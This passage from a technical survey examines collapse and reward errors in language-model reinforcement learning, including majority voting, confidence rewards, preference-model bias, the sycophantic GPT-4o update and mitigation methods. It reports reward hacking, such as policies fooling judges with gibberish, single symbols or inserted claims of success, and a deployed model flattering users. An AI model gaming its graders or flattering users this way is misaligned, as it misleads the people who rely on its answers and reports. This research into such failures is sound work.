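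At its peak, rewarding majority answers roughly doubled the base model's accuracy, whichever question set was used for training. Compared with rewarding correct answers, it matched the best result on the MATH and AIME questions and reached about 75% of the final result on the harder DAPO questions. The model probably learned less from the votes than the doubling suggests, because its scores also rose under random rewards.

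On the DAPO questions, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the model trained on correct answers kept improving. The voting reward and the KL divergence from the base model both jumped at the same time. Training on the MATH questions led to a similar collapse after more than two passes through the data.

The collapsed model wrote what looked like random tokens, followed by the same final answer to almost every question. The vote counted only these final answers. Token entropy was very high, so someone watching for entropy collapse would have missed the problem.

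This differs from the loop in the worked example, where the model settles on a favourite answer to each question separately. At 16 questions per step, one pass through the DAPO set takes about 1,090 steps, so accuracy peaked when the model had seen only about half of the questions, each once. No wrong answer could have won repeated votes on the same question by then, so the errors must have spread from one question to another.

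Shafayat and colleagues explain that the reward allows this because a policy that gives the same answer to every question always agrees with itself, so it earns the maximum reward. A policy that reliably solves every question earns the same reward but is much harder to learn. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem.

A constant answer has the same advantage as the word "python" in Egashira and colleagues' experiment, because the model can use it on every question. But "python" earned the reward from the start, whereas a constant answer earns it only on questions where it is already the most common answer. It may therefore spread slowly until it is the most common answer to enough questions, and then very quickly. That would fit the sudden jump in reward, though the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

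The KL penalty was too weak to prevent the change. With a coefficient of 0.001 and a reward difference of 1, the odds of the rewarded answer under the best penalised policy are e^1000 times their original value.

### Confidence and entropy as rewards

A model can also supply its own reward without a vote, by being confident. He and colleagues list several versions, each calculated from the token probabilities π(y_t) in a single answer y:

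| Reward | Formula | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Negative token entropy | −(1/\|y\|) Σ H(π) | Few plausible choices at each position |
| Self-certainty | (1/\|y\|) Σ KL(U ‖ π) | Next-token distributions far from the uniform distribution U |
| Average log-probability | (1/\|y\|) Σ log π(y_t) | Tokens that the policy considers likely |
| Probability | Π π(y_t) | Answers that the policy considers likely as a whole |

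Here \|y\| is the number of tokens and H is entropy. Another version uses only the final answer and rewards a large gap in probability between the two most likely tokens at each position.

All of these formulas depend on the wording as well as the final answer, which gives the policy other ways to raise its reward. If an answer has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, its average log-probability is −0.105. Adding 100 tokens with a probability of 0.999 each raises the average to −0.053, so a policy rewarded for average log-probability can increase its reward by padding its answers. A reward based on the probability of the whole answer favours short answers instead. That probability is 0.00003 for the original 100 tokens but 0.35 for an answer of 10 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each.

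Voting ignores everything except the final answer, so it has neither bias. EMPO, a softer kind of vote, rewards each answer by the share of rollouts that agree with it. In the worked example, the leading wrong answer would receive 0.40 and the right answer 0.35. EMPO does not treat the right answer as a complete failure, but the wrong answer's share still grows faster.

He et al. trained models with voting and confidence rewards and found that accuracy rose and then fell with every reward. They argue that all these rewards sharpen the model's initial distribution, which strengthens its existing preferences instead of adding knowledge. They think the choice of reward affects when the collapse happens but can't prevent it, and that the timing depends more on how well the model's initial confidence matches correctness than on engineering choices.

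The choice of reward can make a large difference within a fixed training budget, however. Wang and colleagues compared TTRL with RENT, which rewards low token entropy, using five models and six benchmarks. They reported accuracy at the end of training instead of picking the best checkpoint, so early gains that later disappeared did not count. Compared with the starting models, the 30 runs of each method ended like this:

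| Reward | Higher accuracy | Lower accuracy | Collapsed before the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote (TTRL) | 23 | 4 | 3 |
| Low entropy (RENT) | 7 | 12 | 11 |

Some of the changes were smaller than a percentage point, and the comparison comes from a paper proposing a different method, so RENT may not have had the best settings. But both methods started from the same models and trained on the same questions, so the models' initial preferences can't explain why entropy rewards failed so much more often.

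### Damage that average accuracy hides

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked accuracy on individual problems, whereas most reports of voting give one figure for a whole benchmark. They applied TTRL to three models, with 64 votes per problem, and used 32 of those rollouts for each update. They counted a problem as degraded if the model's accuracy on it started at 50% or higher and later fell by more than 20 percentage points. They counted it as learned if accuracy rose from below 15% to at least 50%.

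Overall, 21.6% of problems were degraded and 0.7% were learned, a ratio of about 31 to 1. The balance varied greatly between models. On MATH-500, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy before and after | Degraded | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.9% → 52.1% | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.2% → 81.0% | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.9% → 89.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the accuracy gains are largely an illusion of learning. The ratio exaggerates this because the definitions of "degraded" and "learned" aren't symmetrical. A problem that goes from 30% to 100% counts as neither and is classed as showing no significant change, although making a partly solved problem reliable is what voting does when it works. Qwen3-4B gained 36 points with only 0.4% of problems classed as learned, which suggests that the categories miss most of the improvement.

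The Llama figures are also hard to reconcile. Llama's accuracy on the degraded problems fell by 63 percentage points on average. Given the share of problems in each category, its final accuracy could have been no higher than about 45%, but the reported figure is 52.1%. That figure may come from an earlier checkpoint. The evidence that accuracy fell sharply on some problems is still strong, but the claim that average accuracy masked declines on more than half of the problems is less secure.

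Wang and colleagues found less damage in a related experiment. When they adapted the same Llama model to MATH-500, it still solved about 90% of the problems its initial vote had solved, and it also solved some new ones. They used larger batches and a higher sampling temperature, and they defined a solved problem differently, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

Lin and colleagues call the period before the damage becomes permanent the correct-answer extinction window. Among the Llama model's MATH-500 problems that ended up degraded or were never solved, the right answer won about 58% of votes at first but almost none in the last third of training. Degraded problems rarely recovered.

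During this window, the winning answer often changes from one vote to the next. The frequency of these changes, called the flip rate, can be measured without an answer key. For the Llama model on MATH-500 problems, the right answer appeared in 41.1% of rollouts while the flip rate was high, but in only 3.3% after the rate fell. The flip rate typically dropped before average accuracy did.

A falling flip rate shows when votes are settling on an answer. Votes settle on right answers as well as wrong ones, so a fall isn't in itself a sign of damage.

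Majority voting did little damage when the model failed or solved most problems. The Llama model scored 0% on AIME 2025 both before and after training, so it had almost no correct answers to lose. Qwen3-4B already solved most MATH-500 problems reliably, so most of its votes reinforced correct answers. The damage was worst between these extremes, where the Llama model often produced the right answer but also produced plausible wrong answers that could get more votes.

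### When agreement ends in collapse

The strongest claim is that collapse is inevitable if training goes on long enough, which follows from both the collapse proposition and the account by He and colleagues. This is persuasive if collapse means a loss of variety, because with a weak KL penalty each vote makes the winning answer more likely, until almost every rollout agrees. But accuracy doesn't have to fall. If the most common answer to every question is right, the policy becomes unanimous and correct, and the reward stops changing it.

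A weaker claim is that the outcome depends on whether the model's initial confidence matches correctness. This fits many of the results with voting. On the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, Wang and colleagues got these results with TTRL:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 39.5% | 10.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 53.6% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 55.2% | 65.9% |
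| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.4% | 76.1% |

The weakest model lost the most and the strongest one improved. But the two models in the middle started within two points of each other and moved in opposite directions, so initial accuracy alone isn't enough to predict the outcome. Voting should greatly help a model that scores 50% because the right answer is narrowly ahead on every question, but it can't improve one that scores 50% because it is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest.

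He et al. propose measuring this match by training a model with a self-supplied reward and counting the steps until it collapses. They report that models that take longer to collapse also gain more from later training with correct answers. The step count may reflect more than the model's initial favourite answers, though, because the model in Shafayat et al. collapsed into giving nearly the same answer to every question, including questions where its initial favourite was right.

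The third claim is that short adaptation to a small set of questions avoids collapse. He et al. found that small datasets prevented it even when all the initial favourites were wrong, and they recommend self-supplied rewards mainly for test-time training. One possible reason is that a model can memorise a separate favourite for each of a few dozen questions. Once it answers each one consistently, the advantages fall to zero and training stops before the model collapses. With thousands of questions, there are always new disagreements, and giving the same answer to every question may be the easiest way to remove them.

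Avoiding this kind of collapse doesn't protect individual questions. A policy's samples can all agree on a wrong answer to any one of them while the policy still writes normal solutions and performs well elsewhere. MATH-500 is a small set by the standards of reinforcement learning, yet Lin and colleagues still found lasting damage to performance on some of its 500 problems.

A small dataset didn't guarantee stability either. In one run, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Almost all of the pseudo-labels were wrong from the start. The average share of rollouts that agreed with the majority vote rose throughout training to nearly 100%, while accuracy fell to zero. The drop in accuracy was small, because the model started at only 0.8%, or about eight correct answers in 960 attempts. Without an answer key, though, the rising agreement would have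 looked the same as successful training.

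## Preference models, model judges and multi-step agents

Requests for advice or a short story have no answer key, and majority voting can't score the replies because hardly any two are the same. Developers therefore use a second model to supply the reward, either a preference model (the reward model used in RLHF) or a model judge, which reads an answer and grades it. Either can have a bias that applies to almost every prompt, and a policy can exploit that bias as widely as the policy in the arithmetic experiments exploited the word "python".

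### How a slight preference becomes a dominant style

Most preference models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the reward gap between two answers equals the log of the odds that a rater prefers the first. If 55% of raters prefer one style to another of equal quality, the gap is log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. In the best policy under a KL penalty, a gap of d multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(d/β). For two styles that the reference model uses equally often, the odds in favour of the preferred style become:

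| Raters who prefer it | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.04 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 55 to 1 |
| 55% | 1.2 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 500 million to 1 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 58 to 1 | 10^17 to 1 |

If half the raters lean slightly towards each style, their preferences cancel and the gap is zero. A bias that most raters share remains, and collecting more comparisons only measures it more precisely.

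Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters share a typicality bias, a preference for familiar and predictable text. They use a base model's probability for an answer, π_ref(y), to measure how typical it is, and write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y) + noise

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. Raters found the more typical answer more helpful, with α = 0.57 when typicality was measured with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 when it was measured with GLM 4.5.

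Putting this reward into the formula for the best penalised policy gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Without the bias, γ is 1 and equally useful answers keep their original proportions. With it, γ is greater than 1 and the most common answer gains on the others. Suppose a model knows four equally good jokes:

| | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C | Joke D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
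| Reference model | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| α = 0.57, β = 1 | 48% | 31% | 16% | 5% |
| α = 0.57, β = 0.1 | 87% | 13% | 0.8% | 0.01% |

The bias can also favour a wrong answer. If a misconception is ten times as probable as the truth under the base model, its typicality bonus is larger by 0.57 × log 10, or about 1.3. The true answer then earns a higher reward only if its usefulness exceeds the misconception's by more than that. The HelpSteer test doesn't show how often this happens, because it compared only answers with equal correctness ratings.

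The estimate is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. *Verbalized Sampling* estimated α from log-probabilities per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If raters respond to the average log-probability per token, γ for an answer of n tokens is 1 + α/(βn). At β = 0.1, that gives 6.7 for a one-token answer and 1.06 for a 100-token one. Typical wording may also be clearer, so some of the apparent bias may be a reasonable preference for clear writing.

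Other evidence links the narrowing to preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which fine-tuning on example answers preserved variety, while DPO, a method that trains directly on preference pairs, reduced it. After this training, for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the answers all had the same meaning. This measures only variety, so the one remaining answer could be right or wrong.

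Raters don't cause every repeated pattern, though. The same paper reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's frequent stories about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Not every tuned model collapses, either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that model output was sometimes more varied than the text it should have matched, depending on the model and dataset.

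### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

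OpenAI trains these updates with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because it can favour agreeable answers.

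A made-up example shows how a modest change in weights could do this. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If user ratings have 20% of the weight, the candid answer scores 0.72 and the flattering one 0.66. At 30%, the candid answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.69. If both styles start out equally common and β is 0.01, this change shifts the best policy from favouring candour by about 400 to 1 to favouring flattery by nearly 3 to 1.

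OpenAI did not catch the sycophancy before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and launched because of the positive user response. That response was weak evidence because the trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If training on user approval had rewarded sycophancy, a trial that measured approval could favour it too.

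In its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its later explanation is broader, but OpenAI calls it an early assessment and reports neither a test that removed one change at a time nor a figure for how often the updated model flattered people. The case is good evidence that a reward can shift a deployed model's usual behaviour, but it doesn't show how dominant flattery became or how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

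### Reward errors that harm, do nothing or help

Whether a reward error does damage depends partly on what the policy already tends to write. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse this for the ordinary softmax update, which is biased towards common answers, and compare training on the true reward with training on an imperfect one.

The examples below use the rewards from one of their simulations. The best answer earns a reward of 1 and makes up 1% of the policy's output, a mediocre answer earns 0.8 and makes up 30%, and a bad answer earns −1 and makes up 69%. The average reward is −0.44.

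| Error in the reward | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The bad answer gets more than the best one | Harmful | The policy learns the bad answer |
| The bad answer gets 0.9 | Harmful | It is above average and common, so the policy stalls on it |
| The bad answer gets −0.8 | None | It is still below average, so it still becomes rarer |
| A one-in-a-million bad answer gets 1 | None | It is too rare to affect the update |
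| The mediocre answer gets −1 | Helpful | The policy no longer stalls on it |

The last row is surprising. With the true reward, the mediocre answer's logit rises about 26 times as fast as the best answer's at the first step. The best answer's probability falls to about 0.04% before recovering, and with η = 1 it takes roughly 14,000 steps to pass 50%. If the reward wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the best answer passes 50% in fewer than 40 steps.

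This benefit depends on the starting probabilities. If the best answer started at 30% and the mediocre one at 1%, the best answer would pass 50% after two steps with either reward.

Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough. The theorem assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and answers that share no features. When answers do share features, learning the mediocre answer can change the probability of the best one. The mediocre answer may not be an obstacle if the best one becomes more likely, but the policy may never reach the best answer if it becomes less likely.

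Errors on rare answers are also harmless only for a limited time. In the theorem about them, an error is harmless if the answer's probability is below a threshold, and this threshold shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. In the train puzzles, for example, the listing shortcut became common late in training.

To test the theory on a language model, Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction the model followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the half-point reward could lead the model to learn only that one, while the stricter reward could teach it both. When the instructions were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work.

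The stricter reward is sometimes worse. If the model follows one instruction 60% of the time and the other 5% of the time, independently, only 3% of rollouts follow both. As a result, 78% of groups of eight rollouts contain no success and produce no update. In some of the paper's other runs, the model learned both instructions quickly with half points but failed with the stricter reward.

The theory also suggests a better way to choose a preference model. The usual measure, ranking accuracy, is the share of comparisons in which the preference model scores the better answer higher. Shang and colleagues didn't count a ranking mistake if every worse answer still scored below the policy's average, since those answers shouldn't gain probability. They trained four language models with 13 preference models each. The adjusted measure was usually a better predictor of how much the language models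 improved, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A preference model's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is therefore a poor guide to how well a policy will learn from it.

### Judges that score better but train worse

Mathematical answers allow a more direct test of this problem, because a judge can compare them with a reference answer. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, first measured three rule-based checkers. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only 86% of correct answers. To recover some of the correct answers that the checkers had rejected, the researchers used a small language model to recheck every rejected answer.

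The experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the judge, both as released and after fine-tuning to judge answers. Each version supplied part of the reward for training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. In the table, precision is the share of accepted answers that were correct and recall is the share of correct answers that were accepted, both measured on answers the rules had rejected. The last column gives each run's average score on six mathematics benchmarks at its best checkpoint.

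| Reward | Precision | Recall | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | – | – | 55.0% |
| Rules and untuned judge | 68% | 49% | 57.3% |
| Rules and fine-tuned judge | 73% | 62% | 55.6% |

Fine-tuning improved the judge on both measures but removed most of its benefit in training. Youden's index J would also have been misleading, since it was higher for the fine-tuned judge than for the untuned one (roughly 0.57 versus 0.44). These values are based on about 17% of the answers being correct, which follows from the 17% precision of random guessing.

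The table understates the damage because it reports the best checkpoint. After about 450 iterations, the reward from the fine-tuned judge jumped, but GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy did not rise with it and later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long strings of gibberish, and the judge accepted these answers. On another training set, Skywork-OR1, accuracy with the fine-tuned judge dropped from 58.7% to 55.5%.

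The researchers then attacked the judges directly with 13 kinds of fake answer. Fine-tuning raised the success rate of misleading opening phrases from 21.7% to 35.0% and of empty symbols from 23.6% to 29.5%. But it lowered the success rate of gibberish from 20.8% to 10.6%, even though gibberish was one of the tricks the policy discovered. Testing with a fixed set of attacks doesn't establish the worst case, and reinforcement learning will keep reinforcing any string that fools the judge. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was simply too weak to exploit the untuned judge.

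The type of judge also mattered. Both DeepSeek judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, so a fake answer can influence that reasoning. xVerify-3B gives only a verdict, and no attack in the main comparison fooled it more than 1.1% of the time. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout training.

Rejecting model judges altogether would make some trained models worse. On a set of general science questions where the rules recognised only 47% of correct answers, a model trained with both the rules and the untuned judge scored 3.6 points higher than one trained with the rules alone. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise found that a strong model judge became much more important when answers were harder to check.

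A model judge can also give a higher score to an answer that claims to be correct. The Qwen team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a model to predict what a computer environment will return after an action, such as what a terminal will print after a command. A judge scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The policy learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. These additions raised the score without making the prediction more accurate.

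The Qwen team confirms that this exploit occurred but does not say how many predictions contained it. As with OpenAI's account of GPT-4o, it is therefore unclear whether the behaviour reached mode dominance or was only common enough to cause concern.

The team also tried a judge that had to decide whether a prediction could have come from a real environment. Training barely made progress, mainly because the judge rejected too many good predictions. If a prediction is identical to the real output, a judge asked to tell them apart can only guess. Once all eight rollouts in a group are that good, their rewards are effectively random and the updates are mostly noise. In the arithmetic experiments, the policy could avoid false negatives by changing its format, but here it had no way to improve a prediction that was already perfect.

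### The Echo Trap

An agent acts over several turns and sees the result of each action before choosing the next. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models on four tasks. In Bandit, which needs only one turn, the model chooses between options with uncertain payoffs. In Sokoban, it pushes boxes into place, in Frozen Lake it crosses a slippery grid, and in WebShop it shops on a simulated website. Each batch had 16 rollouts for each of eight starting situations, with up to five turns per rollout. The reward depended on the whole sequence of actions.

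Performance on Bandit and Sokoban improved at first and then collapsed under both GRPO and PPO. Early Bandit answers reasoned in varied ways about what the options might mean, but later ones repeated a fixed template. Wang and colleagues call this the Echo Trap, in which training amplifies phrases that happened to accompany reward and suppresses exploration. This may happen more easily in longer tasks, because GRPO gives every token in a sequence the same advantage. A stock phrase that appears in all five turns of a successful attempt therefore gets five positive updates.

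The spread of rewards often changed before performance did. In the Frozen Lake run with PPO, the standard deviation of rewards fell sharply at step 40, but the average reward did not drop until step 90. The gradient norm spiked at about the same time as the reward dropped, and runs rarely recovered after such spikes.

A falling spread in rewards is an ambiguous warning of collapse, because rewards also become more equal when every attempt succeeds. In Bandit with PPO, the spread reached its lowest point around step 70, but the average reward kept rising until about step 120, so stopping at the low point would have missed about 50 steps of improvement.

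Equal rewards stop GRPO from learning, but almost equal ones can be worse because GRPO divides by their standard deviation, so a trivial difference can cause a large update. The researchers subtracted 0.1 for a badly formatted response. Suppose 15 rollouts succeed and score 1, and a sixteenth succeeds but scores 0.9 because of its formatting. Its advantage is then −3.87, the same as if it had failed completely.

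This can't explain the PPO runs, because PPO estimates advantages with a separate network. But removing situations where rewards varied little also helped PPO. In Frozen Lake, training on the 75% of situations with the most varied rewards delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and using only the top 50% prevented it. This suggests that situations with little variation in reward contribute to the collapse, at least in small models on simple tasks. WebShop, where the model started with a high success rate, did not collapse under either algorithm.

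*Qwen-AgentWorld* reports a related collapse caused by repetition in the prompts. The Qwen team had split each recorded interaction into one training example per turn, so later examples repeated all the text of earlier ones. Interactions averaged 13.4 turns and about 19,000 tokens, so a batch could contain many near-copies. Training collapsed quickly until the team used only one turn from each interaction. The team connects this to the Echo Trap, although in *RAGEN* the repetition developed in the policy's own answers rather than being present in the data from the start. Near-identical prompts probably push the shared weights in the same direction, so a chance error in the reward has a larger effect.

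Agents can also stop reasoning without losing accuracy. In *RAGEN*, the model's written reasoning shrank over 200 training steps from an average of 66 tokens to 18 in Bandit and from 307 to 90 in Sokoban. Reasoning was useful in Bandit, where models trained without it scored 81% instead of 100%, but made little difference in Sokoban, where they scored 20.7% instead of 21.5%. Wang and colleagues also found that, because the reward depended mainly on whether the actions worked, some attempts earned high rewards even though their reasoning was incoherent or described things that weren't there.

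## Measures against collapse and what each can repair

Most of the methods below address only the loss of variety, which can happen even when the verifier is perfect. They change how training spreads probability among rewarded answers. A policy can also learn wrong answers while staying varied, and repairing that requires changing which answers get the reward.

### Changing the update rule

The simplest change is to raise clipping's upper limit, usually from 0.2 to 0.28. *DAPO* introduced this as Clip-Higher. The probability of a rare token with positive advantage can then grow by up to 28% per batch instead of 20%, so a token at 1% needs at least 16 batches to pass 50%, down from 22.

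Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, both proposed by Cui and colleagues, act only on the tokens that do most to lower entropy. For token i in a batch, they measure this as

c_i = (log π_i − mean log π) × (A_i − mean A)

where π_i is the token's probability and A_i its advantage. Clip-Cov drops the updates for a few randomly chosen tokens with high c_i. KL-Cov keeps the updates for the highest-ranked tokens but adds a KL penalty, on those tokens alone, for moving away from the policy that drew the rollouts.

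Suppose the mean log-probability is −0.3 and the mean advantage is 0. A token with 95% probability in a rewarded answer, with an advantage of +1.73, has c = 0.43. A token with 1% probability in a failed answer, with an advantage of −0.58, has c = 2.5. A common token can't score much higher, because its log-probability is already close to zero. The extreme values therefore belong mostly to rare tokens in failed answers, which fits Yu and colleagues' finding that covariance is far more concentrated there. Both methods seem to work largely by stopping training from eliminating rare tokens that happened to appear in failed answers.

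verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for an open-source training library, gives these accuracies for Qwen2.5-32B:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.8% | 16.2% | 84.2% |
| Wider upper clipping | 35.6% | 22.3% | 77.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 32.3% | 22.7% | 87.0% |
| KL-Cov | 36.8% | 30.8% | 84.6% |

Wider clipping gained almost as much as KL-Cov on AIME 2024 but lost seven points on MATH-500. Across seven benchmarks, KL-Cov beat GRPO by an average of 6.4 points for this model and 2.0 for a 7-billion-parameter one. The AIME differences are less dramatic than they look, because each competition has only 30 problems and 15 points is fewer than five of them.

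Positive-advantage reweighting, from Jin and colleagues, multiplies the loss on every token with a positive advantage by a weight λ between 0 and 1. In the version that follows entropy H, with a target of 0.2, the weight changes at each step by

λ → λ − 0.05 if H < 0.2, and λ → λ + 0.05 otherwise

and stays within its limits. Training starts at λ = 0, so at first the model learns only from penalties. It takes at least 20 steps to reach λ = 1, which is ordinary GRPO.

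Jin and colleagues compared all four methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained only on mathematics. Accuracy and the first pass@64 column are averages over five mathematics benchmarks. The second pass@64 column is an average over one coding benchmark and one instruction-following benchmark.

| Method | Accuracy | Pass@64, maths | Pass@64, other tasks | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.4% | 68.4% | 55.3% | – |
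| GRPO, four updates per batch | 45.0% | 71.3% | 52.5% | 0.02 |
| Wider upper clipping | 44.0% | 73.8% | 49.3% | 0.54 |
| Clip-Cov | 45.0% | 75.8% | 51.8% | 0.21 |
| KL-Cov | 43.5% | 74.4% | 51.6% | 0.20 |
| Reweighting | 45.7% | 73.2% | 50.0% | 0.19 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 44.1% | 74.4% | 53.2% | 0.12 |

All four methods kept pass@64 in mathematics higher than GRPO did with the same number of updates, but none raised accuracy by as much as a point, and KL-Cov lowered it. All four also did worse than GRPO on the other tasks. In the last row, taking one update per batch instead of four matched KL-Cov's pass@64 in mathematics. This weakens the case for the more elaborate methods, though the simpler change needs more rollouts for the same number of updates.

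These methods don't change which answers have positive advantages, so they can't correct a faulty reward. Wider clipping could even worsen its effects, because a rare behaviour that triggers the faulty reward can also become 28% more likely per batch. The methods don't guarantee stability either, as Yu and colleagues' failed Clip-Cov run showed.

### Penalties and targets that keep other answers alive

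An ordinary KL penalty should preserve the proportions among equally rewarded answers, but training estimates the penalty from the policy's own rollouts. Once a mode is so rare that no rollout contains it, the estimate includes nothing that would bring it back.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, avoid this by sampling from the original model. Before training, they draw eight answers to each question and set aside the questions the model usually gets right (at least six of eight for Llama, seven for Qwen). They train on the remaining questions with ordinary reinforcement learning and no KL penalty. For the questions set aside, they ignore the reward and minimise a divergence from the original model, using stored correct answers.

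With forward KL, the loss for a stored answer a is log π_ref(a) − log π(a). The first term is fixed, so minimising the loss raises the probability of the stored answer. The model is therefore trained again on its own earlier successes. A method that produced 1% of those successes still makes up about 1% of this training, even if the policy no longer uses it.

The other version uses the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which caps the penalty for dropping an answer. If an answer becomes a hundred times less likely, the penalty is 4.6 under forward KL and 0.32 under JS. If it becomes a million times less likely, the penalties are 13.8 and 0.35.

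The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries for BIRD, then tested it on BIRD, on a second query benchmark named Spider, and on six sets of mathematics problems:

| Method | BIRD, one answer | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Maths, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
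| Forward KL with rehearsal | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| JS with rehearsal | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

Forward and reverse KL did about equally well on BIRD, as the theory predicts when all correct answers earn the same reward, but they differed on tasks outside the training data. The stored answers were all database queries, so rehearsing them must have preserved mathematical ability through shared weights, presumably by keeping those weights closer to their starting values.

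*The Choice of Divergence* attributes the collapse to reverse KL itself. The comparison does not fully support this claim, because the new method also adds rehearsal and withholds the reward on mastered questions.

Rehearsal can also reduce accuracy. When the researchers applied both losses to every question, pass@16 on BIRD rose to 76.6%, above the untrained model's, but single-answer accuracy fell to 57.4%, below GRPO's. A milder setting, which set aside only the 8% of questions that the model had solved eight times out of eight, reached 73.5% on pass@16 and 61.4% on single-answer accuracy. The method preserves variety but can't correct the direction of learning, because the stored answers are selected using the verifier. If the verifier accepts "python", answers containing "python" can enter the rehearsal set.

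Distribution matching gives the policy a target that covers every answer in the group. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, call their version DMPO. For a group of rollouts with rewards r_i, the target share of answer i is

p_i = exp(r_i/α) / Σ exp(r_j/α)

The policy's own share q_i is calculated the same way, with the answer's average log-probability per token in place of r_i/α. The method adds λ times the mean of (p_i − q_i)² to the GRPO loss. With α = 1 and rewards of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, the target shares are 34%, 34%, 20% and 12%, so even the failed answer has a positive target. Only the GRPO term penalises it for failing.

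DMPO's target gives two answers of the same length and reward equal probability. DMPO can therefore make a policy more varied than it was at the start, which an ordinary KL penalty can't do. But it averages log-probabilities per token, which weakens this effect considerably. Take two 200-token answers with average log-probabilities of −0.2 and −0.3. Their shares q differ by a factor of only 1.1, while the first answer as a whole is 485 million times as probable as the second. The paper's proposition that perfect matching makes the policy sample answers in proportion to exp(r/α) is therefore wrong for answers longer than one token.

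The main tests were optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through a set of cities, where many solutions are valid but few are good. The quality ratio compares each solution with one from a standard solver and counts invalid solutions as zero. DMPO scored 43.9% on text problems and 43.1% on problems with images, compared with 40.1% and 38.4% for GRPO. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.5% to 44.5%. The paper claims that DMPO had the highest rate of valid solutions on the image problems, but in its results DMPO reached 61.9% and a rival method that rewards pass@k reached 62.7%.

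These gains in quality are only indirect evidence of variety, since a policy could achieve them by getting better at producing one good kind of route. DMPO also had lower token entropy than GRPO during training. The paper calls this "structured diversity", but counting distinct solutions would test for diversity more directly.

### Averaging checkpoints before reinforcement learning

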